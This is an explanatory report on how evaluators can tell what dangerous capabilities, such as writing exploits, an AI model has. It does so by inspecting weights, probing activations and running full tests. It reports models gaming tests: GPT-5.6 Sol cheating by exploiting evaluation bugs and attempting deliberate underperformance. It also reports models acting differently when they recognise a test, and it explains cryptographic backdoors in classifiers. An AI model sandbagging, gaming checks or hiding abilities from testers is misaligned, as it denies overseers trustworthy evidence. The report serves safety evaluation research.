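It is possible in principle to determine whether any input triggers a given behaviour in a network with fixed weights, limited numerical precision and a maximum input length, though this is not true of programs in general. Each forward pass ends and the number of possible inputs is finite, so someone could check them all. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 inputs of 1,000 tokens, far too many to check in practice. Shortcuts can't always make the search feasible, because a network can encode a logic puzzle so that finding an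 input that triggers a behaviour means solving the puzzle.

Rice's theorem applies to the class of systems that can use unlimited external memory and run indefinitely, which a model with tools might approach. Even for this class, a method can work on many systems and return "unknown" for the rest. The theorem also limits every algorithm, including those that run the program and observe its behavior, so it gives no reason to prefer elicitation to inspection.

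Cryptography sets a more serious limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a malicious trainer could add a backdoor to any classifier using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't find such an input without forging a signature, but an analyst with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

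Their other construction hides the backdoor from that analyst too. It uses a simple type of network that computes many features of the form

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where x is the input and g and b are random, and learns only how to combine them. The malicious trainer chooses each g so that its product with a secret vector s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this reverses the sign of every feature and so flips the classifier's decision. To anyone who doesn't know s, the values of g look random. Telling them apart from honest values would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers assume is infeasible.

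This result shows that such hiding is possible in a particular kind of network, when the trainer controls the randomness and the analyst has realistic computing power. It doesn't imply that ordinary training hides skills in this way. Khilar describes later work that extends such constructions to larger image models and, for one class of deep networks, makes them work even against analysts with unlimited computing power. All of these results assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Kaneko has argued that an attacker who can only fine-tune on poisoned data is in a weaker position, because a model can't acquire a trigger-checker that is too hard to learn.

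A developer examining a model it trained itself has little reason to fear such an attacker, but a company that buys or downloads a model has more reason to. Running the model wouldn't solve the problem. Kabra and colleagues cite cryptographic backdoors that no efficient method can elicit.

### What the weights support today

Weights are good evidence about where a model came from. Each weight in a lightly fine-tuned copy stays close to its value in the parent, while two networks trained independently usually don't have their units in matching order. Someone could disguise a copy by reordering its units, but this leaves the singular values of each matrix unchanged, so an analyst could still find the match.

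Comparing weights can also show that a model hasn't changed since it was tested. If an inspector compares the weights a company is using with the weights evaluators tested and finds them identical, the test results apply to the model in use, as long as the surrounding software hasn't changed. A match rules out fine-tuning after the test, which a developer's own training records can do only if they are complete.

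When two models' weights do differ, the size of the difference is a poor guide to its importance. In another of Kundu's experiments, Claude edited 6,144 of the roughly 752 million weights in a small Qwen model, or 0.0008%, and raised its score on a maths test from 6.7% to 58.1%. The model had been repeating itself until it ran out of tokens, and every answer it finished had been correct. The edit mostly helped by getting it to finish its answers. Claude found the problem through practice runs, but an inspector looking only at the two weight files would have seen almost identical models.

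Claims about a specific dangerous skill are much harder to support. None of these studies tested whether a model that writes working exploits can be distinguished from one that doesn't by its weights alone. A backdoor is easier to detect because it links a particular trigger to a response, while exploit-writing draws on the same knowledge of memory and code as ordinary programming.

A fair test would use many fine-tuned copies of one model, some much better at writing exploits than others, and check whether a reader could rank them by skill from their weights alone. The set would need to include copies that were trained on exploits without becoming good at writing them, or the reader could succeed just by detecting what each copy was trained on. The testers would also have to measure the true ranking by having the copies write exploits.

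## What do a model's internal activations reveal before it acts?

Unlike its weights, a model's activations depend on what it is asked. If the developer in the running example gives its model a flawed program, asks for an exploit and stops after one forward pass, the result is thousands of unlabelled numbers. The developer needs a way to judge from them whether the exploit would have worked.

### How to build a linear probe

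The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) built one to predict whether a model would write a program that passes its tests, a skill close to exploit-writing.

Di Cicco gave 444 programming problems to a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and recorded its activations at the last token of each problem, before the model began its answer. For each problem, each layer produced a list of 2,560 numbers, h. The model then wrote its program, and Di Cicco ran the tests and labeled each h 1 if the program passed and 0 if it failed.

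The third step is to fit the classifier, which estimates the chance of success as

p = σ(w·h + b).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h is the weighted sum of those numbers, b shifts the total, and σ is the logistic function. Fitting means choosing the w and b that make the observed labels most likely, with a penalty for large weights. With 2,560 numbers and only 444 examples, a linear classifier could match almost any set of labels perfectly, so Di Cicco first compressed the numbers into a smaller set of combinations that kept 95% of the variation.

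The last step is to test the probe on new problems. Di Cicco fitted it on 80% of the problems, tested it on the rest and repeated this with 50 random splits. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training problems, because picking the layer with the best test score would have made the probe look better than it was.

The average AUC was 0.881, so about 88% of the time the probe ranked a problem the model would solve above one it would fail. Problem length alone gave an AUC of 0.657. When Di Cicco removed the part of each activation that length could predict, the probe's AUC fell only to 0.842, so the probe was mostly not measuring length. It might still have been measuring some other sign of difficulty, since the problems ranged from easy to hard.

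### Where a trivia probe works

A probe would be more useful if it worked on subjects it wasn't trained on. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the end of about 60,000 trivia questions, then checked its answers. Instead of fitting a logistic classifier, they averaged the activations for the questions it got right, did the same for the ones it got wrong, and took the difference:

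w = μ_right − μ_wrong.

A new question's score is how far its activations lie in this direction. The team compared the probe with a classifier that was also trained on trivia but used only a numerical summary of the question's text. The table gives the range of AUCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe on activations | Classifier on text |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
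| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| School maths problems in words | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier was slightly better on trivia for five of the six models, but much worse on cities, birth years and arithmetic. The activations therefore seem to contain information about the model's chance of success that the question's wording doesn't. About 160 examples were enough to train a usable probe, and a probe trained on 2,560 did as well as one trained on the full set.

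The probe was close to useless on the maths problems, which take several steps of reasoning. Activations do contain information about success at maths, however. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs between 0.68 and 0.85 for probes trained directly on maths problems in three small Qwen models. Success at maths and success at trivia therefore probably lie in different directions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions learned from their narrower datasets were mostly at right angles to one another. There is apparently no single internal signal of success that a developer could find using trivia and then use to predict success at exploits.

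Probes also predict less accurately when a model reasons at length. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest to the highest, its success rate on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible classifier still reached 0.76 at the highest level, so some of the information remained in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. Leading models now often reason at length before answering, which is a problem for any method that uses only the activations up to the end of the question.

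### Hard tasks or a weak model?

A probe that predicts whether a model will fail at a problem can score well by detecting how hard the problem is, without picking up anything about that model's abilities.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that attempted two software repairs ten times each, succeeding nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor that uses only these two success rates has an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, but it can't separate successful attempts from failed ones at the same repair. In the datasets the team examined, more than 99.9% of the comparisons used to compute a typical AUC were between attempts at different tasks or by different models.

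Researchers replayed recorded software repairs by two open models and read the activations after one, three, five and ten turns, where a turn is one message or action by the model. When they compared only attempts at the same task, probes did hardly better than chance, with average AUCs of 0.513 and 0.509 (chance is 0.5).

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found a stronger signal in a small model solving logic puzzles. For pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one incorrect, a probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning ranked the correct answer higher 74% of the time, though there were only 73 pairs. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, which means much of the information was already in the text.

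This matters less for assessing a capability, because the developer wants to know which kinds of flaw its model can exploit, not whether one particular attempt will fail. It therefore needs to measure differences between tasks, and those differences must reflect how hard each task is for this particular model. A probe that has only learned which flaws are hard in general would rank them in the same order for a weak model and a strong one.

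Lugoloobi and colleagues studied model activations on maths problems with difficulty scores based on students' results. The activations predicted these scores better (a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). But a probe using GPT-OSS-20B's activations predicted that model's failures better than the students' difficulty scores did, so the probe must have picked up some information specific to the model.

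AUC also measures only ranking. A probe could rank 100 flaws perfectly, from easiest to hardest for the model, and the developer still wouldn't know whether the model could exploit five of them or fifty. To find out, the developer would have to compare the probe's values of p with real results.

### Knowledge that models don't express

So far the probes have predicted what a model will do. They can also pick up things that the model's answers don't show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure a model's knowledge of a fact by giving it many correct and incorrect answers to a question and calculating

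K = (correct–incorrect pairs ranked in the right order) / (all such pairs).

The ranking can come from the model's outputs, such as the probability of generating each answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a linear probe on the activations the model computes while processing the question and answer together. If the probe gives a higher K than every output-based method, the model has what the paper calls hidden knowledge.

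The team tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma but 14% for Meta's Llama, so evaluators can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to a test score.

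One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW has an engine called the B58, and Gemma usually answered "BMW". In 1,000 attempts it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". When asked whether each answer was correct, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98% probability. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the incorrect ones. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though Gemma never generated it.

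This is a good reason not to treat a thousand failed attempts as proof that the model doesn't know the answer. But in these cases the researchers had to supply the correct answer. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the samples whenever it was missing raised it to 32.0%. A similar result for exploits would show that the model can tell a working exploit from a broken one. That would help an attacker who already has many candidates, but it is much less than being able to write a working exploit.

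Probes may also help to show that knowledge is absent. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the OLMo 2 models, whose public training data let the team check what each model had seen. For rare facts in the training data, the internal signal separated right from wrong with a score of 84%, while the models expressed the facts only 54% of the time. For events after the training data ended, probe scores fell from 71–83 to 51–64, with the largest model close to chance.

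A developer that had filtered biological hazards out of its training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, could use such a probe to check the result. The drop in the LUMOS scores is probably exaggerated, though, because the team kept only questions that all three models got wrong in each of 11 attempts. It did this to avoid questions that older knowledge could answer.

### Hazardous words behind a refusal

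None of these probes looked for dangerous content. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, did, using a method that turns activations into words. A model's final layer produces activations that a table, U, converts into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A Jacobian lens does this for an earlier layer by first estimating what the later layers would do to its activations:

scores = U · norm(J·h).

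J is the average effect of a small change in h on the final activations, and norm rescales the result. The highest-scoring tokens give a rough idea of what the model is disposed to write about, next or later.

Yang and colleagues made pairs of Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave one model in each pair only safety training. They trained the other on 1,000 examples of complying with harmful requests before giving it the same safety training. Afterwards both models almost always refused harmful requests, so a test of their behaviour would have found little difference between them.

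The team then gave each model 800 harmful prompts, 100 for each of eight kinds of hazard. They took the 20 highest-scoring tokens from every layer at four points in each response. A separate language model judged which tokens were relevant to the request, and which of those named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it rather than a warning or a reason to refuse.

When the models refused, the lens lists for those with the harmful history contained more hazardous words at all three sizes, but the differences were small. The largest average gap, for the 4-billion-parameter models, was 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra hazardous word in every nine lists. Near the middle of the network, the gap rose to 0.255, or about one extra word in every four lists. When the team left J out of the lens in a check on one training run per size, the gap vanished for the smallest models and more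 than halved for the others.

People checked a sample of 700 prompt–word pairs and confirmed 107 of the 110 words that the language model had marked as explicit hazard terms. This supports the model's judgements of relevance, but it is weaker evidence that the model correctly distinguished means of attack from warnings, which was a separate judgement.

The readout did reveal something about the models that their refusals did not. When Yang and colleagues trained both models in each pair on further harmful examples, the one with the harmful history started complying sooner. In one case, the 4-billion-parameter model refused a request while the word "phishing" appeared in its readout. After training on 200 harmful examples, it gave a harmful answer to the same request and used that word.

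That is evidence about how easily a model's refusal can be removed, not about how good the model would be at phishing. A model needs some representation of phishing to refuse a request for it. "Overflow" might appear in the readout of any model trained on a computer security textbook, but an exploit needs the correct memory address, number of bytes and order of steps. A list of 20 words can't show whether the model could work these out. Even the half-billion-parameter models had a gap of 0.168 for economic wrongdoing, and models that small are unlikely to be good at fraud. Linking the words to ability would require showing that models with more of them in their readouts do better at the dangerous tasks, but the DANGERLENS experiments measured compliance.

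*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of lens just before the model produces the first word of its answer. The paper compares 313 forbidden requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. Its protocol measures whether a model recognises danger, so a model with expert hacking skill and a well-trained chatbot with none could get the same score.

### Does the model use the information?

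A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself instead of reading an answer that the model has already worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They were studying probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels meant nothing, so a probe could get them right only by memorising words. They defined

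selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network could have done nearly as well on the real task by memorising, which is one reason researchers prefer linear probes.

A developer could run a similar control for exploits by giving each software project a random label and training a probe to predict it. If that probe succeeds on new functions from the same projects, a probe trained to predict whether exploits work could also have learned which projects they tend to work in. This is a realistic danger, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that activations identified the project a model was working on with an AUC of up to 1.00. The simplest remedy is to test the exploit probe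 only on projects that were not in its training set.

Even with controls, a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe shows a correlation between activations and a property, not that the property affects the model's predictions. Researchers test for an effect by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes.

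Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in a Gemma model that they had told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They broke the activations down into 16,384 components and ranked these first by how closely they matched the probe's direction, then by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 components were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing components that ranked highly on both flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers. Removing components that ranked highly only for their match to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

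A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a 2025 paper on image models that count objects, found that replacing activations in the middle layers changed the count, although probes recovered little about the count there. A probe that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Interventions have problems too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) notes that they may leave some of the targeted information in place or damage other information.

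A researcher can also label activations by what happens when they are transplanted into another run. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes copying an activation from a run where the model reasons step by step into one where it answers immediately, then labeling the activation by whether the model gets the right answer. It did for 17% of the activations in a Llama model and 28% in a Qwen model. A probe trained on these labels predicts the effect of transplanting an activation, not just what accompanies it.

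Causation may not matter to a developer that only wants a forecast. A probe that correctly ranks flaws outside its training data is useful whether or not the model relies on the same information. But further training or a new class of flaw could break a correlation that held in the original tests, and the developer might not notice until the forecasts were wrong.

### Where would the labels come from?

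The most serious difficulty in building a probe for dangerous capabilities is the second step, labeling the activations. Di Cicco could label them because the model wrote 444 programs and a computer tested them. To train a probe for exploits the same way, the developer would have to let its model attempt exploits and check which ones worked, which is the elicitation it wanted to avoid.

Even a small set of examples can take many attempts to collect if the model rarely succeeds. Suppose the developer needs 160 examples, as for trivia, and wants half of them to be successes. If the model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, getting 80 successes will take about 8,000 attempts, and by then the developer has measured the success rate directly. Di Cicco had a mild version of this problem when trying to study how the model repairs its own failed programs. Only 14 first repairs succeeded, too few to fit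 anything.

The labels also depend on how well someone elicited the behaviour. When Kirin allowed a model 224 tokens per answer, 60.6% of its answers to a set of maths problems counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be scored were correct. A probe trained on the first set of labels would partly have learned to predict which answers were too long for the limit.

If the probe were trained on harmless tasks, the model wouldn't have to attempt dangerous ones to train it. Ordinary programming is the obvious choice, since it requires much of the same knowledge as writing exploits. But a programming probe might not work on exploits. The trivia probe worked on questions about cities but failed on maths problems, and researchers had to test it on both to be sure. None of these studies tested a programming probe on exploits, and doing so would require eliciting exploits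 from at least one model.

Refusals make the transfer even less certain. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that questions to which a model replied "I don't know" scored low on their success direction. Requests that a model is about to refuse might also score low, which would make a capable model with good safety training look incapable. Tasks that a model is about to fail on purpose might or might not score low too.

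A developer could also use the method of *Inside-Out* by having the model read exploits instead of writing them. Human experts would supply working exploits and copies broken by changing an address or a step, and would run each one to label it. A probe would then test whether the model's activations distinguish the working exploits from the broken ones. The model would produce nothing dangerous, although the experts would need a secure collection of exploits. Because the test would measure recognition, the probe's success would be a reason to investigate further, and its failure would be mildly reassuring.

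Labels may be reusable across versions of a model. Kirin trained a probe to rank finished answers and found that it also worked, without retraining, on closely related versions of the same model. If this also holds for exploits, a developer could elicit them once from an early version, train a probe on them, and use it to screen later versions. The developer would still have to elicit exploits from time to time to check how much further training the model can undergo before the probe stops working.

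### Tasks that take hours

Even with perfect labels, a model's activations at the start of a long task would be limited evidence of whether it will succeed, because they can't contain information the model hasn't received. Breaking into a network, for example, may take hundreds of actions, and most of what determines success isn't in the request. The model doesn't yet know which services are running, what errors it will encounter or whether its first ideas will fail.

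Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that predictions improved as three older Llama models worked on repairing software. Comparing attempts at the same task, predictors based on the visible record of each attempt improved from an AUC of 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. But stronger models were less predictable. Across 17 models, the AUC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models whose dangerous capabilities cause the most concern may therefore be the hardest to forecast in this way.

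Reading activations later in the task also gives up the method's main advantage, because a probe that becomes accurate only at the fiftieth step of an attack requires the model to carry out the first forty-nine.

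## What does running the dangerous behaviour show that other evidence cannot?

In a direct test, the model attempts the whole task in a closed environment and the evaluator checks the outcome. An evaluator who already lets a model carry out forty-nine steps of an attack to predict the fiftieth could let it take the fiftieth too. The result of a direct test depends heavily on how hard the evaluator tries to get the model to succeed.

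### Getting a model's best effort

Evaluators usually begin by switching off the safeguards, because refusals and filters would hide what the model can do. Developers can test a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions without refusing. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that even this version may underperform. It might still avoid some dangerous tasks, or imitate a human approach to a problem when another would work better.

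The evaluators then add scaffolding, which lets the model run commands, see the results and try again. Long tasks need extra support because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* used a tool that condenses the record of earlier work, so that a model could continue for up to 50 million tokens. Evaluators also repeat each task, since a model that succeeds once in ten attempts is dangerous if an attacker can try ten times.

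Fine-tuning takes the most work. The evaluator collects a set of dangerous tasks, trains the model on some of them and measures it on the others. The training should get the model to use whatever skill it already has. Too much training would teach it a new skill, and the score would then reflect the training examples more than the original model's ability.

The simplest form of fine-tuning trains a model to copy human demonstrations, which Redwood Research warns can hold it back if its best strategy isn't a human one. Models do work differently from human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, where they checked their scores about eight times as often. Evaluators can avoid limiting a model to human strategies by rewarding success instead, provided they can recognise it. Recognising success is fairly easy for exploits, which a computer can run, and much harder for a plan to make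 a biological weapon. Researchers have also tried fine-tuning on deliberately locked models, where they know in advance which ability it should recover.

### Whether the parts make a whole

Suppose the developer in the running example has shown, in separate tests, that its model can find a flaw, write an exploit and steal a password. The developer still doesn't know whether the model can break into a network. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model, did well on particular problems in finding and exploiting flaws but couldn't reliably put the techniques in order and adapt them over a long attack. Irregular added that better scaffolding might have changed the result. The gap between individual problems and full attacks was smaller for GPT-6 Astra, but it remained. Irregular found that the model solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once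 but averaged 59% on complete attack scenarios.

Full runs also show variation between attempts that an average hides. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, a little over halfway. An evaluator who saw only the overall average might have thought the model always got about two-thirds of the way.

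A model that finishes such an attack must recover from its own mistakes, because some of what it tries will fail. Component tests reveal little about this ability because each starts from a clean position, but longer runs reveal more. AISI explains that older models gained little from larger budgets because they lost track of their progress and couldn't recover from failures. Models released since November 2025 can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow.

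### The Zero Energy test

The best evidence of what running the dangerous behaviour adds comes from Zero Energy, the simulated network that two OpenAI models took over in tests AISI reported in December 2026. It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. Unlike in its earlier simulations, AISI did not plant a weak route for the models to find.

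*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models started on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's systems. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part of the network, and gave them nothing else. The table combines Zorz's figures with the number of runs from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

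| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance (0.78^12) of doing the same, so the true rate on this network is probably above 78%.

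How the models succeeded is as informative as how often they did. AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, says that they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in any of its earlier simulations. A proxy task probably would not have shown it, because whoever writes a test question normally has an answer in mind. The evaluators had no intended answer for Zero Energy, so the models had to find their own route.

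However, a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines, which AISI had not intended. They still had no credentials, but AISI treats their starting point as similar to that of an attacker who already has a foothold. The result is strong evidence that the models can get from partial access to full control, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

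Any test can be hard to score when a model succeeds in a way the evaluator did not foresee. Forkast reports that METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning exploiting bugs in the evaluation to raise its score, at a higher rate than for any public model it had previously evaluated. Such cheating would inflate the score on a maths test, but it is harder to classify on a hacking test, where exploiting bugs is the skill being measured. The evaluator needs to read the record of the run to decide what the success demonstrates.

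### How much the budget changes the answer

Even a perfect score doesn't show how much more a model could do, and AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". One reason is that results depend on the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, 29 times the 2.5 million limit that AISI uses to compare models on its shorter tasks. Its fastest run cost about $50, so if cost is proportional to tokens, even that run used about 22 million. Under the 2.5 million limit, AISI would probably have recorded no successes for a model that succeeds nearly every time.

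GPT-5.6 Sol's failures need the same caution. Thesis9 notes AISI's view that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measured how the token budget affects a model's time horizon, here the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Its 2026 study used 291 tasks and involved ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. Lyptus estimated that horizons had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so increasing the budget fivefold raised the horizon about as much as ten months of progress would.

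Luck may have contributed to that increase. A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, states that Lyptus got the larger figure by re-running the tasks the model had failed. A second attempt will turn some failures into successes by chance, even with no extra tokens, and nobody re-ran the successes to see how many would fail.

*CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can break cryptographic algorithms, gives an idea of how large this effect can be. It re-ran every task for the strongest model it tested, Mythos 5, with 16 hours per task instead of two. On one group of tasks, which includes deliberately weakened versions of algorithms, successes rose from 119 to 164. The model solved 57 tasks it had previously failed and failed 12 it had previously solved. Re-running only the failures would have overstated the gain as 57 instead of 45. Correcting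 for a bias of that size would still leave most of the gain.

The researchers think the extra hours gave Mythos 5 time to build and run its attacks but didn't add any new ability in cryptanalysis. That distinction helps in understanding the model, but it matters less to the owner of the encrypted data because an attacker can wait 16 hours.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. In its illustration, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 50% would take another 3.7 doublings and a budget of about 650 million tokens. The evaluator can stop well before that and extrapolate, but any extrapolated success is a forecast.

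In a separate comparison of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, AISI found gains of up to 59% from raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to achieve these gains. The gains may not extend beyond hacking, since METR's results suggest that some software engineering tasks don't benefit in the same way.

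Evaluators can't keep increasing the budget indefinitely, so AISI and Irregular suggest measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. A model that succeeds in one of ten runs at $10 each has a cost per success of $100. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed often. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget at the lowest point is a sensible one for measuring what an attack costs. It doesn't show the most the model can do, though, and a wealthy attacker might pay more per success.

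### When a failed test can bound the risk

Barnett and Thiergart accept a lower standard for misuse by people, and Redwood Research describes what it would take to meet a similar standard. The evaluators stand in for the attackers, so they must be at least as capable. If 100 skilled contractors work full-time and can't get a model to help with an attack, it is reasonable to conclude that a lone terrorist couldn't either. Both groups can read the same published research, so the comparison still holds after some progress in tools, provided the contractors repeat their work when better methods appear.

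The comparison fails for models whose weights anyone can download, because no developer can hire a team to match everyone who might work on such a model over the following years. It also fails against a large government agency, which might have better tools than the evaluators and far more money. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs on Zero Energy. AISI didn't measure how much an expert's guidance would help the models, but it expects that such guidance, better scaffolding or a larger budget could improve the results.

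The deployed system must also stay similar enough to the tested one that the test conditions still cover it. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version, a difference that could be chance. But it also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A government relying on the first test would have been wrong about a model with the same name a few weeks later.

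Redwood Research proposes repeating the evaluation whenever the conditions change. If the model stays on the developer's secure servers, the developer can notice a dangerous improvement and restrict access. Once someone has stolen the weights, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, even if a later test reveals the danger.

The developer of the exploit-writing model could reasonably claim that an amateur using the protected version this month is unlikely to get a working exploit, because skilled staff failed to get one with the safeguards off, the best available tools and 100 million tokens per attempt. The developer would need to test again after the next update to keep making this claim. The failed attempts would provide almost no evidence about what a foreign intelligence service could do with a copy of the weights.

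### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the model performs as well as it can. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that an interaction is part of a test instead of ordinary use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from mentioning it and from acting differently because of it. Evaluators most want to know about the change in behaviour, but mentions are the easiest to count.

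Counting how often a model mentions being tested can give a misleading picture of how often it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate of unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who read only the models' reasoning would have thought that awareness had fallen sharply.

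Activations might reveal that a model has recognised a test even when it doesn't say so, but checking this requires knowing when the model has recognised one. Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognised an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They then tried ten linear probes, 22 versions of the Jacobian lens, and language models trained to answer questions about activations, but none reliably predicted the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared.

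That result is discouraging for anyone hoping to screen out affected tests, but it mainly concerns exam-style questions. With a prompt that reminded the model of its training, the symbol appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, but in 5% of its answers to a set of harmful requests. In ordinary conversations, it appeared 14.8% of the time.

Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that adding or removing statements of awareness had little effect on open models' benchmark answers. By contrast, Schoen and colleagues found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned a test. In other experiments, models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning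 that they were being tested.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the model was aware of being tested, according to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that internal measures indicated such awareness in Mythos Preview in about 29% of test scenarios. When researchers suppressed the related activations, the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little.

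Most of this evidence is about propensities. If a model behaves better when observed, a test of its honesty is hard to trust. To make a capability test misleading, the model would have to do worse on purpose and know which ability to hide. Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of the samples. Its strategies for gaming the test were therefore ineffective, though a model that guessed better would be harder to catch.

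Awareness can't explain the successes on Zero Energy, but it could in principle explain failures such as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Sol more likely lacked the skill, since it also scored well below GPT-6 Astra on each of Irregular's three sets of hacking tests. But this judgement relies on those other scores, because the failed runs alone don't show why the model failed.

### From a simulated network to a real one

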